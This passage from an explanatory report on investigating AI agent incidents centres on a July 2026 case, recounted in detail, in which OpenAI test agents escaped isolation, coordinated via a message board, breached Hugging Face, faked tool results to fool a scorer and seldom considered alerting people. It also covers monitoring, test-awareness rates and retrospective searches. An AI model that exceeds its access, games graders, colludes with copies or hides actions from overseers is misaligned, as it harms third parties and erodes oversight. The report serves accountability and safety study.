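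A repair can also test the explanation, provided the auditor checks the behaviour in real use. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks after incidents led it to pause internal use of the model. It turned the failures it had seen into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in deployment. If the support agent passed such a test but kept writing false notes to real customers, either the explanation would be wrong or the test wouldn't resemble the job closely enough.

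### METR's scales and questions

To compare incidents with different causes, METR rates them on two scales. *Overreach* measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, such as by breaking out of a closed environment or using resources it wasn't supposed to have. *Deceptiveness* measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. If the support agent closes tickets in the billing queue and openly reports doing so, the incident may rate high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. An incident in which it wrote a false closing note would rate low on overreach and high on deceptiveness.

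Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the task's bounds, through getting past routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the incidents within each tier, considering how hard the same action would be for a person (for overreach) or how hard it would be to discover reliably (for deceptiveness).

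METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies the scales to 44 cases that METR collected for its risk report on February and March 2026.

| Where the cases came from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private reports from companies | 2 |

Overreach and deception occurred together in 25 cases. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the 25 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

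METR's 44 cases don't show how common such behaviour is, or which company has the worst models. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones it considered most interesting. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic because METR drew heavily on Anthropic's public system cards. Companies may also have missed or withheld more severe incidents.

The collection offers some evidence about motives. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Together with METR's finding about hard tasks, this fits a learned habit of pursuing success better than it fits a long-term plan, but it doesn't explain any individual case. The overreach scale can't do that either, because it counts only what an agent did knowingly. The person or model rating an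 incident must first decide whether the agent knew it was exceeding its task.

On 28 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer about such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises them. Investigators should first establish what happened:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
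- How did the agent's reasoning change over the course of the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, and did copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

They should then look for the cause:

- Can anyone trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned repairs reliably address the cause?

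METR wants investigators to be able to answer these questions by running every model involved in similar situations, interviewing staff and searching the training data for earlier examples. It also suggests ablations that remove parts of that data. Investigators can answer most of the first group of questions from logs alone, but they need replays for the question about worse behaviour in other circumstances and access to training for the causal questions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and recommends a narrower one first so that the public gets basic facts sooner.

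### What can defeat the search for a cause

Investigators cannot replay an incident once nobody can run the model. After OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, ChatGPT users could no longer query the sycophantic version. In the Hugging Face investigation, investigators had transcripts but could not query the model. A related model may be a poor substitute, as the missing-image results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show. A company that withdraws a model after an incident should therefore keep a working copy with its harness and settings.

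An auditor who cannot run a replay can look for changes that occurred while the model was in use. If the company had added "no reply" to the ticket form on 10 March, the auditor could compare false notes from before and after that date. This comparison is weaker evidence than a replay because other things may have changed in the same week. Williams and colleagues found that a model's rate of misbehaviour often varied more within one period of deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may account for some of that variation.

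Random variation also makes small tests unreliable. If the support agent writes a false note in 10 percent of replays, there is about a 12 percent chance that 20 replays will contain no false notes. One replay without a false note after a repair is therefore almost no evidence that the repair worked. Rare behaviour needs far more runs. An investigator would need about 8,500 randomly chosen conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of calculator hacking at GPT-5.4's rate. Starting from conversations where the behaviour has already occurred should reduce that number, but the result will apply only to those situations.

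Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. OpenAI says that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test, Williams and colleagues showed it complete runs and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. It seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions.

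A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about the people or systems overseeing it. Such thoughts appeared in 62 to 76 percent of runs in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.12 percent of real conversations. The rate in replays was again close to that in real use.

This is a strong reason to replay real conversations instead of inventing scenarios, but the auditor's own changes can still make the agent suspect a test. A sentence such as "nobody will check this ticket" would look strange in a support manual, and if the agent then wrote fewer false notes, that suspicion might be the reason. The auditor can make the change in a form the company already uses, such as a revised manual page, and include the irrelevant-sentence condition to see whether any odd addition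 has the same effect.

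## A full investigation: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test, with some safeguards switched off, of how well two of its models could exploit known software vulnerabilities. It intended the agents, which were separate copies of these models, to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, some private data and four private collections of code. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

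Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each investigated the incident. Hugging Face examined the attack from its own side, OpenAI had the agents' records, and METR studied part of those records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Signals before the attack

The test was called ExploitGym. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three earlier occasions when its staff saw part of the problem.

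| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
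| 5 July | The shared store of software packages had crashed under heavy use by agents. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took the store offline, preserved its data, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about |

The response on 5 July was substantial, but it dealt mainly with a compromised server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at the time, or understand what communication between agents meant. Yet responders at the company had identified a message board eight days earlier.

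Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC an agent reached the internet, and that afternoon agents began posting messages again. Before closing a case like this, responders should check for earlier alerts about the same server or evaluation, and pass on what those alerts showed about the agents' behaviour as well as the software.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It's hard to judge how conspicuous those signals were, because OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts its staff handled in those weeks. OpenAI also says that the monitor it now runs on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the monitor, and the company already knew what the monitor should have caught.

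### Connecting the two cases

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package store. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. The agents had triggered the alert through later actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the tool would not have raised this alert.

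Investigators made the connection on 20 July, in three steps:

1. They found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Among the files they preserved from it were Hugging Face credentials.
2. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own incident.
3. Hugging Face reported that the name of OpenAI's package server, and the same account at Organization 1, had also turned up in its investigation.

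Matching credentials can be weak evidence, because the agents had collected some of theirs from public web pages, where other attackers could also have found them. The shared account has a similar weakness, because its login details had also leaked. The server name is stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use OpenAI's package server. It is very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

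Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack contains about 17,600 actions, grouped into 6,280 clusters. A reconstruction from the victim's side can establish what the intruders did there and when, but it can't easily show how many agents were responsible, because one busy program and hundreds of agents may leave similar traces. Determining the agents' motives required OpenAI's records, which contained their reasoning.

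### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for an outside inquiry:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
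6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions on the list METR had published the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other questions from that list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

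OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
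| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

METR reassembled the files that agents had posted in fragments, which reduced the 1.2 million entries to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus some entries it couldn't classify.

The transcripts were a bigger problem because many ran to millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of model time that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers repeated searches and other analysis.

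OpenAI also limited METR's processing speed, to 40 million tokens per minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would have taken almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. METR eventually searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour, so the higher limit saved it many hours.

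### Choosing which transcripts to read

OpenAI collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used. The message board's address was also one of these signs, but about 1,200 agents used the board, so the search either required more than that sign or didn't cover every run.

This kind of selection suits a security team that wants to know how intruders got in, but it's less suited to explaining their behaviour. It tends to leave out agents that used the board but never joined the attack, so investigators can't work out what share of agents joined. It can also miss how the attack began, because it grew out of joint projects that agents had been running on the board for days. METR traced a sample of messages to their writers and found that the set was incomplete even as a record of the attack.

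After the second visit, METR still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. On 3 August it had proposed that OpenAI collect broader data. OpenAI said collecting everything would take much longer, so METR continued with the existing set and described the gaps in it. In its next draft, METR warned that important events might be missing, and OpenAI then collected a more complete set.

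This time OpenAI used a simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The new rule selected agents by where they had been, regardless of what they did there, so it included agents that only read the board and agents that refused to join the attack. METR could now follow a message from its writer to its readers, which helped it understand shorthand that had made little sense before. For example, it discovered that one agent had assigned work to hundreds of others.

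The router company would face a similar choice if it investigated its agent's false closing notes. It could read only the tickets with false notes and learn how the agent words them. If it read every ticket where the customer stopped replying, it would also learn how often the agent writes a true note in that situation.

The second search also had gaps. METR reviewed about 1,300 different transcripts in all, so the second search must have missed roughly 100 from the first set. It also couldn't find agents that communicated only outside the board, but METR judged that other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

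### Putting the events in order

METR estimated when the agents acted by using points where the current time appeared in an agent's transcript. The program that found these points accepted a date only if it came from a suitable tool result and fitted the order of the transcript, because a date in a file the agent was reading could be years old. If no current time appeared early in an agent's run, METR could sometimes use the creation time of the agent's first message on the board.

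The 20 exact times from OpenAI were used to check both the program and the estimates. In ten of the actions, the agent had seen the time, and METR's figures were correct to within a few seconds, so the program read such times properly. The other ten actions fell between known times, and METR's estimates for them were off by up to a few minutes.

A comparison of the two published accounts provides another check. All times are UTC.

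| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares Hugging Face credentials on the board, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| An agent first obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs its own command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The accounts agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because METR relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. They also disagree about how many working credentials the agent found in the first event. METR reports two, while OpenAI reports 14.

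Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect METR's account of how the attack spread, because the spread took hours. They matter more in determining whether one agent copied another or had the same idea independently. METR found several agents that seemed to have made a discovery before the agent known for it, and noted that inaccurate times could explain this.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, but it didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

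### What the agents did, and why

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found it. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but was running without some of its usual safeguards.

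About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's search also counted activities that clearly helped the attack, such as looking for leaked credentials, so not all of them necessarily got into Hugging Face's servers. Of 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack, more than 90 percent joined, although some may have done so only briefly.

How ExploitGym works helps explain why they joined. An agent has to obtain a secret piece of text, called a *flag*, by exploiting one particular vulnerability in a program. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing this. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags.

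The agents spent much of their later effort trying to understand or deceive this scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems contained information about it. As far as METR could establish, they were mistaken about the check, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. They could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

METR had an AI analyst label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

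| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and interest in solutions or other agents' runs for about 30 percent. METR concluded that the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer and that stealing answers was secondary.

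OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. The labels alone aren't enough to decide between this account and METR's, because METR didn't check them carefully and the two motives overlap. An agent might want the records of earlier runs either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it. METR's better argument is that the agents could already produce the flags and that many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. That makes METR's account more convincing, though interest in solutions was evidently common too.

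Both accounts suggest that the test contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

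An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models failed to solve a smaller share than that, so they may have solved some of these tasks by unintended means, or the estimate may be too high. Tasks without a known solution still seem to have been an important cause of the agents' search for other routes, though, as in other audits, this doesn't excuse what they did next.

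**Did the agents know that the attack was off limits?** METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and often found agents writing that the attack, or other cheating, was unintended. It found none that concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Some agents raised ethical concerns, and one decided not to take part, but such concerns rarely limited what the agents did. In a search of the full set of transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried to.

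### Errors by the AI analysts

For each of the twelve kinds of behaviour METR searched for, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A second AI analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up the context and wrote a report. The investigators then read parts of these reports and checked some of the original passages.

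The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. METR says it didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches. Extra computing power couldn't fully solve the problem of scale, because people still had to understand and check the results.

METR describes several kinds of error:

- An analyst preparing an early chart left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
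- Another analyst invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the false tool records that METR found on its last visit.
- A model used to sort messages couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer, so METR combined the two categories.

An auditor can catch the first two errors with ordinary programs. One program can count the runs that went into a chart and compare that number with the full set, and another can calculate any claimed difference directly from the data. Behaviour that a search has missed is harder to find. METR discovered the false tool records in a follow-up analysis of the earlier search for deception.

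The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to private Hugging Face code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first may have made the action sound *too* concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

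This resembles the problem of judges that accept an agent's account of its own work, but here it could affect an entire investigation. The analysts decided which incidents the investigators read about, so any bias they had could affect both which cases were selected and how they were described. METR warns that it may have described the agents too charitably and made their teamwork seem more impressive than it was.

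Another reason for caution was that METR was using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to investigate copies of itself and a closely related situation. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

A second opinion from another developer's model would have been useful, but either OpenAI would have had to let confidential transcripts leave the company, or the investigators would have had to run an openly available model on OpenAI's machines. The two models could still have made the same mistakes, so people would also have needed to read a random sample of the transcripts.

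METR expects its report to contain errors nobody has caught. It thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it did find. But people couldn't have read this much material in six days, and the main facts don't depend on the analysts alone. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records also show that the attack took place, and the board shows that the agents were cooperating. The motives and the fine distinctions between projects are less certain, because METR had to rely more on the analysts for those.

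### False entries in the transcripts

The agents tried to make their transcripts look better to the scorer they imagined. METR found that at least 20 percent of them showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier searches with looser definitions gave about 50 percent. METR found falsified tool results in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set.

The true number is probably somewhat higher. METR's search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. All the successful cases METR saw were small, obvious tests. In one, the tool returned a test word where the transcript should have contained a different word.

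METR also looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. It argues that agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages before they could erase all evidence of their actions, and that it would have seen some of those attempts. This is reasonable, but it relies on searches that had already missed simpler cases.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is difficult to reconcile with METR's finding of false results in the transcripts themselves. OpenAI may have meant changes to entries already in the log, and METR also found no successful change of that kind up to 13 July. A falsified tool result would not count as such a change, because it was already false when the log recorded it.

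The false entries seem to matter little for the inquiry's main findings. The agents apparently did not try to manipulate their reasoning text, and they discussed their experiments openly in it. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people, and these mostly concerned people at Hugging Face and other targets.

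### Objections to the inquiry

Critics generally praised the investigators' work but objected to its terms, arguing that the team was too small, the period too short and the questions too narrow. Some also refused to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could remove information from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

METR accepted OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could describe the terms of the inquiry and publish a statement about the redactions. In that statement, METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR can therefore warn readers about an important gap without revealing what OpenAI removed. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and METR revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

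Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on this. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model. Those details have little bearing on the order of events but could be important for explaining why the model behaved as it did.

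METR took no payment apart from the free model time. It says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. The critics of METR's independence are therefore right that the relationship influenced the report, though there is no evidence that it changed a finding.

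METR considers OpenAI to have been forthcoming and to have set a valuable precedent by giving outsiders access while it was still investigating the incident itself. The history of the inquiry partly supports this. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Without the last visit, METR would have had to publish conclusions based on a minority of the relevant activity.

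The lack of access to the main model is a more serious limitation than the redactions. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, for good security reasons, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could report what the agents wrote about their motives, but it couldn't replay a transcript with a solvable task, a clearer rule or no message board to test what had led them to attack.

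## Re-examining old records after an incident

The Hugging Face investigation gave OpenAI detailed descriptions of behaviour it hadn't been looking for. Auditors can use these descriptions to search older records for the same behaviour, which might appear even in runs that passed every check at the time.

Suppose the router company learns in August that its support agent, unable to find out when a spare part would arrive, once logged in to a supplier's private stock system with a password from an old email. The agent gave the customer the right date and closed the ticket, and the company counted the run as a success.

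### From one case to a search

The auditor first stops the automatic deletion of old records, then does the following.

1. **Describe the case at several levels of detail.** The narrowest description is the supplier's web address together with that password. A broader one is any login with a password that nobody gave the agent. The broadest is any use of an outside system that its owner didn't intend.
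2. **Search the stored runs.** A text search can find the address and a rule can find logins, but the broadest description needs a judge. Its instructions should include the confirmed case as an example and a permitted login as a counterexample.
3. **Rank the hits by possible harm.**
4. **Confirm by hand.** A person reads the transcript and, where possible, compares it with the supplier's login records.
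5. **Notify those affected.** The notice should give the date, the account the agent used and what it saw or changed, so that the supplier can check its own records and replace the password.
6. **Revise the descriptions and repeat,** including for months already searched.

A person should read the hits with the highest expected harm first, because the judge's confidence alone is a poor guide. Suppose the judge is 95 percent sure that the agent read a supplier's price list without permission, and 30 percent sure that in another run it changed a delivery address. If the auditor rates the harm at 1 for the price list and 10 for the address, the expected harm is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 and 0.30 × 10 = 3. The address should come first, even though the ratings are rough guesses.

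Broader searches find more cases but take much more work. In this invented example, a person needs ten minutes to read each run.

| Search | New runs to read | New cases confirmed | Reading time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's address and password | 9 | 7 | 13 minutes |
| Any password nobody gave the agent | 231 | 12 | 3 hours |
| Any unintended use of an outside system | 1,660 | 12 | 23 hours |

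Whether the last search is worthwhile depends on how serious its twelve cases are. The auditor should also record which version of the search covered which month, because a statement that June was reviewed could otherwise mean only that someone searched June's records for one password.

### OpenAI's review

OpenAI is carrying out a search like this, covering tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow down the results, and human investigators then examine each remaining case. The work uses about 7,000 graphics chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day, or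 at least 45 million dollars over 90 days.

Even $500,000 a day doesn't pay for a close reading of every transcript. METR's inquiry used about $300 of model time per transcript, including repeated searches. At that price, the budget would cover fewer than 1,700 transcripts a day, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone. The two costs may not be directly comparable, but the gap is so large that the review has to begin with a cheap search.

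If the broad search and the three AI reviews each kept 90 percent of the real cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, human reviewers would see only about 66 percent of those cases (0.9⁴). One month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. This is fairly good evidence about incidents of that size, which leave traces in many runs, but weaker evidence about small ones.

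Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, says that OpenAI's search focuses on models that accessed and changed websites, or that used passwords and other credentials. That focus makes sense for finding people to warn, but it would miss an agent that stayed inside OpenAI's systems and falsely reported that its tests had passed.

OpenAI's categories include bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials and *agent spam*, or posting material on other people's websites. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* gives the example of agents using public wiki pages as message boards. The review also found harm to people whose data OpenAI held. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services,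 and that OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls or affected the availability of its services, and says it errs on the side of notifying. A notice doesn't mean the agent saw private information or compromised a system. The total will keep rising as the review covers more months, even if no agent misbehaves again. Government sites are common on the list partly because research tasks often direct models to authoritative public sources.

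### Months between the event and the notice

The Australian cases show how long this can take. In June, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's agents were looking up answers to questions about Australia, including one about public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The agents accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, including a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says they accessed no individual patient, medical or crime records.

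| | Medicare statistics | New South Wales fire history |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained access | 18 June | June |
| OpenAI found the case | 11 August | 29 September |
| OpenAI told the government | 10 September | About 48 hours later |

The exact Medicare dates come from Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the case and another 30 to tell the government. The volume of data can explain the first delay but not the second. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI sent the notice to a publicly available email address. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

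In the New South Wales case, an agent queried a national parks service and obtained summary fire statistics that weren't publicly available. It took at least three months to discover this, though notice then came quickly. The Guardian attributes the gap between the two disclosures to the amount of data. OpenAI had already found misconduct from June by mid-August, so finding one case from a month doesn't mean the search of that month is finished.

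Press counts of these cases differ. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, which carries an ABC News report, calls the fire service the second agency to be hacked. The Guardian calls it the sixth government site that OpenAI had notified. The two outlets probably counted different things, since OpenAI sends notices in cases that a reporter might not call a hack. An auditor can avoid this by counting runs, sites and organisations separately.

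### Records that no review can search

More computing power cannot fill a gap in the records. In an unrelated fault, OpenAI lost some of the audit logs for its developer platform (OpenAI, 2026). The fault began in November 2025, when the company split one service into several and set up one of the new ones incorrectly. OpenAI discovered the fault through a customer's report and opened an incident in February 2026. It had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. Such an alert would be useful in any logging system.

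Much customer use also cannot be re-examined, because some customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the developer stores no content. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, reports that OpenAI is testing a system that checks such content automatically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that the company's staff would see only an alert's category and severity, while the customer would receive the full alert.

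This arrangement protects privacy, but OpenAI could not search the content again using a definition written six months later. The customer would have to run that search on its own records.

### Anthropic's look-back

A company can learn what to search for from another company's incident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. SBS reports that Anthropic found the cases in a review it had launched days earlier in response to OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The models had used weak passwords and other basic techniques.

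The oldest of these cases could have gone unnoticed for three months or more, yet the review found them within days. This suggests that the evidence was already in Anthropic's records and had been missed mainly because nobody had searched for it. An auditor could start with the configurations instead of the transcripts, list every evaluation that had unintended internet access, and read those runs first.

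According to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, later testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites.

The number of transcripts says little about how many cases the search could have missed, because that depends on its recall. If the search has recall r and misses cases independently, the chance that it overlooks all of k cases is

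(1 − r)^k

A review with 90 percent recall would miss a single case only 10 percent of the time. With 50 percent recall, it would still have a 6 percent chance of missing all the cases if there were four. High recall seems achievable for this question because a text search can find every visit to an address ending in ".gov.au", though deciding which of those visits were improper is harder.

### What outsiders can see

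Hugging Face detected the July attack itself. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* notes that the company had already reported the intrusion to the FBI when OpenAI notified it on 20 July. An affected organisation has records of what happened on its own machines, and the agent usually can't control all of those records. The organisation also doesn't depend on the developer to decide what is worth disclosing.

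Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that researchers documented activity by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German-language coding site, going back to mid-May and reportedly including more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

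OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki incident resembled others it had already shared. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, with a conventional response and prompt disclosure, but regarded the wiki activity as another instance of known misalignment. The wiki's operators had to deal with the same edits however OpenAI classified them. A review should therefore decide whom to notify based on how they were affected, and record the cause separately.

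Outsiders have more trouble establishing who was responsible. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that agents made unapproved edits to its wikis, and it believes OpenAI operated them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Foundation also says the agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A website's records can contain several kinds of evidence for such claims.

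| Evidence | Why it may point to a developer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | It belongs to the developer or to a cloud company the developer uses | Many customers share a cloud company, and visitors can go through intermediaries |
| Name given by the visiting software | It names the developer's agent | Visitors can give any name |
| Text of the edits | It mentions an internal server or test | Once the name is public, anyone can copy it |
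| Timing | The edits stop when the developer ends a run | Other things may have ended at the same time |

Nolan reports that the activity on DseWiki stopped after visits tied to OpenAI web addresses, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI had found out about it. The timing is suggestive, but the visits show only that somebody was looking at the wiki, not who wrote the edits. OpenAI's later confirmation is much stronger evidence.

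Correctly identifying the model may not reveal who was responsible for the edits, since a customer could have told a publicly available model to make them. The website can send the developer the exact times and text of a few edits, and the developer can look for them in its records. An unusual sentence that appears in both places at the same moment leaves little doubt about where the edit came from. This method depends on the developer's cooperation, and if the developer finds no match, its records may be incomplete.

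Outside reports can also help estimate how many cases a review has missed. Suppose a developer's review finds 40 affected organisations. Separately, 10 organisations discover on their own that the developer's agents affected them, and 4 of these are among the 40. The review has found 4 of the 10, or 40 percent. If it found the same share of all cases, the total is

40 × 10 / 4 = 100

Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here. Large incidents are easier for both sides to notice, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. The developer should leave out organisations that looked only because it had notified them. With an overlap of just 4, the estimate would be very rough, but the developer would still learn from it that many cases might remain.

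### Testing a new monitor on an old incident

OpenAI has also *back-tested* its new monitoring on the July records, meaning it ran the monitoring on the stored records without running the agents again. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

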